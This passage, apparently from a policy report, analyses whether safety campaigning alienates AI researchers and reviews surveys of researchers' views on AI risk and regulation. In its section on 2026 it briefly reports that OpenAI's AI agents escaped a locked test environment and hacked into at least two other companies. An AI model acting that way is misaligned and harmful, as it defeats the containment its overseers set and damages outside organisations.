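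Most of the researchers in that estimate study policy, whereas Alexander was worried about people who build and test models. Moving a policy analyst into lobbying does not take an engineer away from safety research. Someone can therefore consistently want many more lobbyists and fear that a hostile campaign would alienate engineers.

The French author also doubted that a single meeting with an official changes much. He or she cited experiments in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the most effective methods of persuasion, shifted voters' attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. If opinions are that hard to change, a campaign may also have trouble turning researchers against safety. Insults might have a larger effect than arguments, but nobody in this debate offered a measurement.

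Advocates who work quietly, without a mass campaign, also risk losing support, though from a political party rather than from researchers. In a 2025 exchange among advocates, one argued that safety specialists had taken technocratic proposals to the Biden administration, and that its adoption of some of them was enough to create lasting Republican opposition. The Washington director thought the opposition was weaker than that, but advised advocates to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties.

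### Three kinds of dislike

People who say that campaigning "alienates researchers" may mean that researchers dislike all regulation, particular bills, or the people proposing them. These claims lead to different predictions.

| What researchers dislike | Surveys | Letters on bills | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All regulation | Most oppose even mild rules, whoever proposes them | The same people oppose one bill after another, and amendments win over few of them | Researchers avoid regulators but still do technical safety work |
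| Particular bills | Most favour rules in general, but support falls when a question spells out certain duties | Researchers sign on both sides and object to specific clauses, and some switch after amendments | Little change |
| The people proposing them | Support for the same rule depends on who appears to be behind it | Letters question the sponsors' motives, and amendments make little difference | Researchers avoid groups linked to the campaign but may do similar work elsewhere |

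Alexander's oilmen belong in the last row. If researchers disliked all regulation from the start, a campaign would have little support to lose, although it might turn passive opponents into active ones.

If researchers object only to particular bills, better drafting should help. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, listed measures that they thought could satisfy both people who fear catastrophe and people who care more about present harms such as surveillance. Governments would hire more AI experts, fund better ways of measuring what models can do, and track incidents as they do in aviation. Developers of high-stakes systems would disclose their test results, submit to independent audits and face clear liability for harm. Both groups already favoured regulation, so the list may not win over researchers who oppose it, although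 researchers would at least gain from the funding for measurement.

Some advocates would object that measures chosen for their wide appeal may do little to prevent catastrophe. The post that criticised the campaign page also warned that officials who had dealt with jailbreaks and bioweapons might consider the problem solved, which would make it harder for advocates to win a law against training the most dangerous systems.

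Dislike of a proposer doesn't always weaken support for regulation. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), urged frontier developers to slow down so that oversight could catch up. David Karpf, a scholar of political communication, agreed that commercial competition could make serious harms worse, but didn't trust an AI company to restrain the industry. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he objected that bank inspectors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties, and that Amodei's independent monitors could not. His distrust seems to have made him want stronger rules.

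Letters are the least reliable way to tell whether researchers dislike a rule or distrust the people promoting it, because a researcher who distrusts a bill's sponsor can usually find a clause to criticise. For example, prominent researchers took opposite sides on California's SB 1047 in 2024, and their stated reasons may not have been their only ones. A survey can test for distrust more directly by telling half the respondents that an AI company supports a rule and the other half that a campaign group supports it.

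A survey showing that researchers' approval of safety advocates had fallen would not prove that Alexander was right about recruitment. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 researchers would consider safety work. A campaign irritates 300 of the 1,000, including 5 of the 50, who lose interest, but it convinces 20 others that the problem is urgent enough to work on. The average researcher may now think worse of safety advocates, but the pool of possible recruits has grown from 50 to 65.

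### What had changed by 2026

By the summer of 2026, some AI companies were asking for limits, though Alexander had assumed that they might see a push for limits as an act of war. In June, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. A week later, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

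The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta both signed. In 2022 Alexander had used Meta as his example of a company that cared less about safety, and Time noted that no Meta employees had signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

The letter asked for less than its title may suggest. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that the letter did not call for anyone to slow down now, and Fortune (2026) described its language as "notably careful and slightly vague". Signing also put few people at odds with their employers, at least at Anthropic and OpenAI, which endorsed the letter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026).

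The statement also comes from employees of frontier companies, while the researchers Alexander hoped to recruit were mostly students, academics and open-source contributors, some of whom may see things differently. In the same weeks, according to the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic was insisting that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Researchers who depend on such models might suspect that limits on frontier AI would benefit the largest companies.

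Public campaigning did not stop these employees from signing. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, gathered over 50,000 signatures for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. That campaign may have made the idea of limits more familiar, had no effect, or kept some company researchers from signing the later letter. The security incident explains the letter's timing at least as well as the campaign does, and ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) linked the incident to the letter. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at another AI company, signed because he thought the letter would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. If he was right, researchers who had kept quiet because they thought they were alone may now find it easier to support limits.

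The claim that safety depends on recruiting researchers may also be growing less true. Anthropic disclosed in June that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its internal code. The French advocate expected AI to speed up technical safety work but not to get people to agree, which would make political work relatively more important.

Alexander's point about voluntary cooperation has held up better. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three enacted state frontier AI laws still called on the companies to agree among themselves on a framework for pacing development. They thought such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

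Companies and campaigners still want different things. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people, but also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that under the proposal, companies would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each step up. On the same day, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the essay but wanted to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. A campaign for an immediate pause is much closer to the kind Alexander warned about, and researchers who signed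 a request for the option to slow down might still see it as an attack on their work.

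## Surveys of how researchers see AI's risks

The two largest surveys of AI researchers asked different questions about risk, so their results can both be right even though they seem to disagree about how worried the field is. In one, at least half of the respondents gave AI a 5% chance or more of causing human extinction or something comparably bad. In the other, only 3% named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future, as their biggest worry. One of the surveys ran both before and after the big public letters about AI risk in 2023, so it offers a rough test of whether campaigning turns researchers against safety.

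### The chance of disaster

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. The project is led by Katja Grace, who argued in 2022 for considering a slowdown in AI. In October 2023 her team wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in a leading machine learning journal, and 2,778 people answered. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the full results in 2025 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

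The team gave each respondent one of three extinction questions at random. The basic version asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher figures. A version limited to the next 100 years also had a median of 5%. The third version asked only about disasters that happen because people cannot control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. That is odd, because the basic question includes those disasters, so its answer should be at least as high. Different people answered each version, so no one contradicted themselves, but many of the figures are probably loose impressions.

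All respondents also assigned probabilities, totaling 100%, to five long-run outcomes of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median probability for "extremely bad" outcomes was again 5%. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Researchers who expect AI to turn out well may therefore still want protection against disaster.

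Respondents may have had in mind a disaster other than literal extinction. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace concedes that some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their comments, and that AI researchers often seem more concerned about problems other than extinction. Newspapers that report "a 5% risk of extinction" claim more than the answers support.

Respondents disagreed about how fast AI should progress. When asked what rate of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 5% chose much slower than the current speed, 30% somewhat slower, 27% the current speed, 23% somewhat faster and 16% much faster. Only about a third wanted slower progress, even though they were told to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, which removes the usual objection that careful developers would lose their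 lead to careless ones.

Respondents agreed more about safety research, which the survey defined as research aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks, and 70% thought society should give it a higher priority. One set of questions described a concern of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that an advanced AI system may follow its instructions literally and produce a result nobody wanted. A majority (54%) called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Scott Alexander hoped to recruit researchers for roughly this kind of work, but many of them may approve of it without wanting to do it themselves.

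### Before and after the letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. Later that spring the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI, which many prominent researchers signed. If such campaigns turn researchers against AI safety, AI Impacts' October 2023 survey should show more hostility to it than its summer 2022 survey.

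| AI Impacts result | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want safety research to have a higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome | – | 14% | 9% |
| Give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance | – | 48% | 38% |
| Think concern about future risks is largely or almost entirely due to misunderstanding AI research | – | 59% | 55% |

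Support for safety research did not fall, and slightly fewer researchers attributed other people's concern to misunderstanding. The large increase in support came before the letters, between 2016 and 2022.

The average estimate of the chance of disaster fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. A backlash against the letters could have caused this, but so could a year of using chatbots that were less frightening than people had expected. Part of the fall may also be an artifact of missing answers. In 2022, 559 of the 738 respondents gave usable answers to this question, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. If the people who quit the survey early in 2022 were less worried than those who continued, the 2022 average was too high.

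This is a weak test of the warning. Between the two rounds, ChatGPT came out and governments began to discuss AI law, so the letters were only one of several things that might have changed opinions. Mostly different people answered each round, and there was no comparison group of researchers who hadn't heard of the letters. Only 263 people answered the safety research question in 2022, so chance could hide a real fall of about four percentage points. Above all, the questions were about safety research, not safety law or the people campaigning for it. A researcher could resent the call for a pause and still want more safety research, which usually brings researchers more grants.

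The comparison does provide evidence that support for safety work did not collapse within months of the first campaign. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but had not released the results by 31 October 2025.

### The greatest worry

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed people who had recently posted AI papers to an online archive. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 of them. Of these, 87% thought AI's benefits equalled or outweighed its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In an earlier official survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%.

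The team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 free-text answers by hand into about 50 categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job loss (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" and worry mainly about how people will use it.

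That 3.4% depends partly on how the team divided its categories. It had separate categories for "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Together, these and existential risk account for at most 12% of answers, and possibly less, because the team could put one answer in up to three categories. But combining categories would also raise the totals for other concerns. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

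The UCL team's result is compatible with the one from AI Impacts. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will end in catastrophe and a 90% chance that it will fill elections with faked videos. She would answer "5%" to AI Impacts and "misinformation" to the UCL team. If every researcher thought as she does, the median estimate of the risk of catastrophe would be 5%, and nobody would name catastrophe as their greatest worry.

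Answers to another AI Impacts question suggest that many researchers think this way. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. 86% of respondents said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same of AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. When the team ranked the scenarios by extreme concern, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals came seventh. When asked about concern instead of probability, AI Impacts' respondents ordered the risks much as UCL's did.

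Lawmakers can use the two kinds of answer differently. A 5% chance of human extinction could justify strict rules even if it were nobody's main worry, just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect. But researchers' greatest worries are probably a better guide to which laws they would spend time helping to write or enforce. A bill on fraud and faked videos might therefore attract more volunteers than a bill on extinction, even among researchers who think extinction is a real possibility.

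### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts asked half of its respondents in which year high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of being feasible, and asked the other half how likely it was to be feasible by given years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance in 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance in 34 years. Respondents also expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047 but every occupation only by 2116, although the two achievements are nearly the same.

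Wording can change estimates of extinction risk far more. In 2023, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post on the institute's later work, the median was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. Grace and colleagues describe a similar gap for extinction caused by AI, but note that these respondents were college graduates and that AI researchers are more used to numbers.

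AI Impacts doubts that its respondents wrote "5%" when they meant something tiny. Someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% but felt obliged to give a whole number would naturally write 0 or 1. Respondents who had thought most about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave similar or slightly higher figures, and one would expect them to give lower ones if the figures were just a slip. These are good reasons to doubt that respondents misunderstood percentages, but they don't show that the estimates are accurate. Separately, in 2022, Karger's team asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction.

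O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all, because they think it treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. AI Impacts answers that every policy already relies on some guess about the future, and that people used to claim nobody in AI was worried. The survey is strong evidence against that claim, but only weak evidence that the risk is 5% rather than 0.5% or 20%. Legislators can use it to judge whether the danger deserves investigation, but they can't rely on the 5% figure to calculate how much a safety law should cost.

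### Who answered

Most of the researchers each team contacted never replied. The UCL team sent 99,516 invitations and reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed answers from 4,260, or 4.3% of those invited. AI Impacts reports 15%, which counts anyone who answered at least one question and excludes email addresses that didn't work. If we count finished surveys against all addresses, the rates are about 13% for AI Impacts and 5% for UCL. AI Impacts offered respondents $50, while UCL offered no payment.

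A low response rate leaves more room for nonresponse bias, though it does not make a result wrong. Suppose 3,500 of 6,500 researchers support more safety research and 3,000 oppose it. Supporters find the subject interesting, so 20% of them answer, compared with 10% of opponents. The sample then contains 700 supporters and 300 opponents, so the survey reports 70% support when the true figure is about 54%. The response rate in this example is about 15%, the same as AI Impacts reported.

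The same arithmetic shows which results response bias could most easily overturn. Support for safety research would lose its majority only if supporters were more than 2.3 times as likely to answer as everybody else. The 87% in the UCL survey would still be a majority if that group were six times as likely to answer. A smaller bias would change the estimate of disaster. Because 58% of AI Impacts' respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, the true median would be below 5% if these people were 1.4 times as likely to answer as the rest. UCL's finding that few researchers worry most about existential risk would hold even if those researchers were only half as likely to respond, since their true share would still be under 7%.

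A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that its sample was skewed toward worried researchers, because unconcerned ones may never have opened the survey. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, had tried to prevent this by sending a vague invitation about "the future of AI progress" that didn't mention risk. About 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, and most of the rest finished. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as the full sample, 5%, so enthusiasts for AI safety did not produce the result.

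That check cannot detect people who refused because they disapprove of such surveys. From a tiny informal poll, AI Impacts guessed that such people made up perhaps 10% of nonrespondents, and thought even that unlikely. If all of them would have put the risk below 5% and the other nonrespondents were like the respondents, about 53% of researchers would still put it at 5% or more, so the median would probably still be at least 5%, though by a small margin.

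If people who have hardly considered the question give the same answer as everyone else, their 5% estimate owes little to expert study. It may be what a well-read person in the field picks up from colleagues and the news. Hundreds of survey responses that draw on the same source count for little more than one opinion, as with the legislator's endorsements in the earlier example.

Selection can distort results far more when the subject itself attracts people. Organisers of an event at Harvard on AI and existential risk asked their audience almost the same question as AI Impacts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer before the event was around 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. Part of the gap may be due to the later date and slightly different wording. Surveys of AI researchers may also have a bias that even a 100% response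 rate would not remove. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that they may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, perhaps because pessimists chose other careers.

O'Donovan's UCL team points out that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the AI Impacts survey, and AI Impacts points out that the UCL team doesn't appear to report any attempt to measure nonresponse bias. Both are right, but AI Impacts did more to find out how much the weakness in its own survey mattered.

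### What researchers share and what divides them

O'Donovan and colleagues summarise two other surveys that help explain why researchers can sound both enthusiastic and alarmed. For a paper published in 2025, Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, with a low response rate of about 8%, and grouped respondents statistically by their patterns of answers. The largest group, 40.9%, was "ambivalent", seeing both high risks and high benefits. Another 20.6% were positive and 9.5% were sceptical. Among the public, 21.2% were ambivalent and 25.3% were sceptical. An ambivalent researcher might support a law that reduces a particular risk but oppose one that threatens the benefits, so their view of the risks or the benefits alone is a misleading guide to their position.

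The other survey covered 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society. Asked to choose, 77% preferred to design systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% preferred to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) directly. This does not necessarily show strong support for caution, because hardly anyone would argue for unacceptable risks. Researchers who chose the first option may disagree completely about which risks are acceptable, which a safety law has to settle.

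In the same survey, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed. A researcher could consistently doubt scaling and still think AGI inevitable by expecting some new method to succeed. The UCL respondents who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than the others to worry most about existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%), but they were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. So campaigners can't assume that a researcher who takes AGI seriously will want to delay it.

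Employers seem to influence researchers' views less than one might expect. Researchers in companies were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But 43% of them thought companies should need explicit permission from creators before training models on their text or images, nearly as many as the 47% of academics who did. Such a rule would be expensive for many of their employers. Haas's test of experts is what they do when their beliefs go against the interests of the people who pay them. By that test, the survey result is modest evidence that company researchers have views of their own, although answering anonymously is much less risky than making a public statement.

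Most surveyed researchers think that AI will probably do more good than harm, that several of its harms deserve serious concern, and that safety research deserves a higher priority. These majorities do not amount to expert consensus. Researchers disagree about how fast AI should advance, whether AGI is coming, and how likely a catastrophe is. Grace and colleagues thought one of the biggest areas of agreement was that a wide range of futures seemed possible. A legislator could fairly cite these surveys to support a research budget, but not to argue for or against a pause.

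### Opinion after 2024

The forecasts in these surveys can go out of date quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the AI Impacts survey, the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047. The average estimated probability of an extremely bad outcome fell over the same period, so the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026 does not by itself show that researchers have become more worried.

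Interviews from 2025 suggest that researchers' views of AI's risks may depend on where they work. Most participants in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) thought that using AI to automate AI research carried serious risks, and those with little concern were largely academics. Since 77% of UCL's respondents worked in universities or research organisations, its survey may understate concern about automated AI research among the people building frontier models. UCL also found that company researchers think the public worries too much, which suggests the opposite, but most AI researchers in industry do not work on frontier models.

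*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025 in which 272 AI experts rated 24 risks over several rounds and could revise their ratings after seeing the group's answers. The panel gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if current practice continued. The bar for catastrophe was far lower than the one behind AI Impacts' 5% figure, since a loss of more than $100 billion or a million deaths was enough. With practical safeguards in place, the number of risks above 10% fell to five. The panel was not a random sample of researchers, and its members' final ratings were not independent.

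Public statements in 2026 were more urgent. In September, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the safety researcher Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". *Pacing the Frontier* now has the support of 1,171 frontier company employees. One of them, Stephanie Chan, wrote that the speed of progress kept surprising her no matter how often she revised her predictions. These statements show that some well-informed people have become more worried, but they don't measure what the average researcher thinks.

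Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, 35% had preferred slower progress. The two figures are not directly comparable, because AI Impacts asked about the speed of all AI progress, and someone may want to restrain the few most powerful models while welcoming faster progress in medical imaging. Still, the gap is wide enough that the even split on speed in 2023 is probably the least safe of the older results to quote. There is less reason to think that support for safety research has fallen, since it held up through 2023 and the events of 2026 gave researchers more cause to want it. Measuring the change in views on speed would require asking the 2023 question again of researchers who publish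 at the same conferences and in the same journal.

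## Surveys of how researchers see regulation

Most AI researchers who answer surveys want AI regulated, but the main surveys provide little evidence of which laws these researchers would accept. An official who wants to follow researchers' views on compute thresholds or mandatory tests needs to know what they think of those particular rules, not just that they favor regulation in general.

### Whom researchers trust to govern AI

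*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 524 researchers from autumn 2019, three years before ChatGPT. The survey went to 3,030 people with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading machine learning conference, and 17% answered at least part of it. Each respondent rated how much they would trust five randomly chosen organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal).

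Respondents most trusted scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations, which scored above 2. The European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Respondents had moderate trust in OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft, and less in Facebook, Chinese technology companies, governments and armed forces. Zhang and colleagues noted that the most trusted bodies played only a small part in AI at the time. This may have helped their scores, since they had had little opportunity to lose respondents' trust.

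The American public and researchers rated two of these institutions very differently. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 adults, the public gave the US military 1.56 and the UN 1.06. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military only 0.73, and researchers as a whole gave the UN 1.74. The two surveys worded the question differently, but the gaps are wide. A plan to put a defence agency in charge of testing frontier models might therefore reassure voters but put off the researchers the agency would need to hire.

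In the summer of 2023, a survey for Axios and Syracuse University asked more directly who should regulate AI. The polling firm Generation Lab surveyed 213 computer science professors at leading American universities, of whom 37% chose a federal agency, 22% a global organisation or treaty, 16% Congress, 4% the White House and 3% the private sector (Generation Lab, 2023). With so few respondents, the 37% has a margin of error of six or seven points, but the federal agency's lead over a global body is too large to be due to chance.

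Syracuse University's *Experts Say Federal Agency or Global Organization Should Govern AI* (2023) described this as majority support for a new federal agency or global organisation. Support reaches a majority, 59%, only when the two groups are combined. A professor who thinks only a treaty will work might see a national agency as a distraction, and one who wants a national agency might think a treaty hopeless, so a bill to create either body could not count on all 59%.

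Experts can want a federal regulator and still doubt that it would do well. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey of 1,013 experts living in the United States. Of these, 53% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and 55% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use it responsibly. The experts had published or presented at one or more of 21 conferences in 2023 or 2024, and 12% of those Pew tried to reach took part. Not all of them were machine learning researchers, since the conferences included trade shows, a finance summit and meetings on law and ethics as well as NeurIPS.

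### Too little regulation or too much

Despite their doubts about the government, 56% of Pew's experts worried more that it would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 28% worried more that it would go too far and 16% were unsure. The American public's answers were similar, at 58%, 21% and 21%, even though the public was far less optimistic about AI. Only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 56% of the experts.

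Among the experts, 56% feared too little regulation and 53% doubted the government's ability to regulate, so at least 9% must have held both views. The true overlap was probably much larger. Such people might support a rule in principle and still oppose a bill that put an agency they considered incompetent in charge of enforcing it. One expert Pew interviewed, who worked at a nonprofit, worried that too much regulation would leave the country behind, but also said that "for us not to have guardrails around [AI], to me, is wild".

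Nonresponse bias is unlikely to have reversed the result. Among respondents, experts who feared too little regulation outnumbered those who feared too much by two to one, so the groups could actually be equal in size only if the first was twice as likely to respond as the second. The 56% majority is less secure, because it would disappear if experts who feared too little regulation were about 1.3 times as likely to respond as everyone else.

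The professors surveyed in 2023 were, if anything, more favourable to regulation. In Axios' *Exclusive survey* (2023), only about one in six thought that AI shouldn't or couldn't be regulated. If researchers disliked all regulation, most would have said so when asked such mild questions. Their resistance to a particular bill must therefore usually come from something else, such as the bill's contents or its sponsors.

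Both surveys came after the public letters of spring 2023. Pew sent most of its invitations on 3 October 2024, days after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that some researchers had signed letters for and others against. Neither the 2023 letters nor the dispute over the bill had turned most of the responding experts against regulation. We can't tell whether these campaigns lowered support, because neither survey has figures from before them.

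Support for regulation among these experts did not necessarily mean support for safety law. When Pew asked about seven possible problems with AI, the most common concern was people getting inaccurate information, with 70% extremely or very concerned. About two-thirds were that concerned about impersonation, and 25% about job losses. Generation Lab surveyed 216 professors in October 2023, and Axios' *Expert survey* (2023) reported that if they could regulate only one aspect of AI, 34% would choose misinformation and 20% national security, the second most common choice. A professor who wanted a law against faked videos would count as a supporter of regulation in these surveys, even if that professor saw no value in rules for frontier models.

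Polls of the American public also suggest caution about relying on one figure from a general question. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a 2025 survey across all 50 states that offered nearly the same choice as Pew's, in which 41% feared too little federal regulation, 27% feared too much, and about a third were unsure. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a March 2026 survey in which 74% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Public opinion probably did not swing from 58% to 41% and then to 74% in less than two years. Different samples and wording must explain some of the difference, though a new president and new events could also have changed opinions.

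Researchers' views may have moved as much since 2024. Stanford HAI used Pew's survey to compare experts' views with the public's on jobs, medicine and elections, but the figures it reports on regulation cover only the public.

### Suspicion of companies and fear of capture

By late 2023, technology executives were meeting senators privately and asking for regulation of their own industry. In the October survey, 56% of professors called the companies' leaders "extremely" or "somewhat" disingenuous in these calls for regulation. Axios connected this result with the common criticism that the largest companies favour regulation because smaller rivals would find it harder to comply.

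These results are some evidence about whether researchers reject rules because of who proposes them. Most professors distrusted the executives who were asking for regulation, but a few months earlier about five in six had thought that AI should and could be regulated. Professors can therefore distrust a sponsor and still support regulation in general, though their distrust could defeat a particular bill. Neither result shows what professors thought of safety campaigners, whom Scott Alexander worried about.

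A 2026 survey included a more direct question about regulatory capture, but few of its respondents were machine learning researchers. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, collected 362 responses between April and June from its members and those of partner institutes abroad. Brandt and Segal reported in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that regulatory capture was among respondents' top concerns, along with job disruption and democratic backsliding. Only 5% expected regulators, courts and similar institutions to have kept pace with AI by 2035.

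The finding on regulatory capture is weaker than it sounds. CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked where the failure of institutions to adapt was most likely to cause social or political instability. It offered four answers and a space for others. Three of the four became the "top concerns", and the fourth was that courts would be unable to deal with harms from AI. Respondents didn't have to think of regulatory capture themselves, and those who chose it did not necessarily think it had already happened.

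Only 232 respondents described their work, and 17% of them, or about 39 people, gave their main field as AI or computer science research. About 23 people worked for AI labs or infrastructure companies, and some of them were probably among the 39. The 130 respondents who left the profile blank may include others. The results therefore mostly reflect the expectations of people who work on foreign policy, business and government. CFR asked respondents what they thought would happen, so the results don't show what they thought should happen.

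Some of those forecasts bear on advocacy. More than 70% of respondents thought that a serious AI accident would make international governance more coherent, which fits Kingdon's idea of a policy window. They were less sure about large protests against AI, which 44% thought would have the same effect and 35% thought would have hardly any. Officials and their advisers may misjudge what influences them, but these answers suggest that many people close to government don't regard protest as useless.

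### Employers, countries and fields

University and company researchers differ most on questions about companies. In *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, a chapter of Pew's report, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) found that 60% of university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The gap was much smaller for the government's ability to regulate AI, in which 56% and 48% had little or no confidence, and it could be mostly chance because the sample included only about 200 company experts. The chapter doesn't give separate university and company figures for the question about too much or too little regulation.

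Academic and industry researchers' views are even closer on specific practices. University College London's survey found this on creators' permission, and in 2019 Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups over how openly researchers should share their methods, code and models. Employment seems to be associated more with researchers' opinion of companies than with their opinion of rules. It may not be the cause, because people who distrust technology companies may avoid working for them.

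Legislators who hear mostly from company scientists may therefore get a more trusting view of the industry than the field as a whole holds. This matters most when they are choosing between independent audits and developers' own reports, because that choice depends on how much they trust the developers.

Researchers who took their first degree in China trusted both Chinese and Western technology companies more than those who studied in the United States did. Zhang's team also asked how important it was to manage the risks of competition between the United States and China over AI, on a scale from 0 to 3. Respondents educated in China rated it 2.26, those educated in the United States 1.90 and those educated in Europe 1.59. The American public rated it 2.52, which suggests that appeals to competition with China will work better on voters than on researchers.

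There is much less evidence about how researchers' views on regulation differ between countries. The Axios and Pew surveys covered only people in the United States, and 84% of the CFR respondents who gave a location were in North America. A European official can't safely assume that researchers in Paris or Munich would answer as Pew's experts did, particularly because researchers there already live under the AI Act, while the Americans were speculating about what their government might do.

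Interpreting the results also depends on the respondents' fields. Generation Lab surveyed only computer science and engineering professors, who know how models work but may know little about agencies or treaties. Axios warned that their views might reflect their understanding of technology more than any political expertise. Pew's wider sample included people who study law, ethics or business, but its results don't show whether they favored regulation more than the people who build models. Haas would not expect such a mixed group to behave as an epistemic community, though Zhang and colleagues called AI researchers an "emerging" one.

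### From regulation in general to a particular law

The summer 2023 survey of professors is the clearest sign of a gap between support for regulation in general and support for specific policies. Generation Lab also asked how to regulate AI, with options such as liability frameworks and requirements that a person oversee an AI system's decisions. No option got more than 16%.

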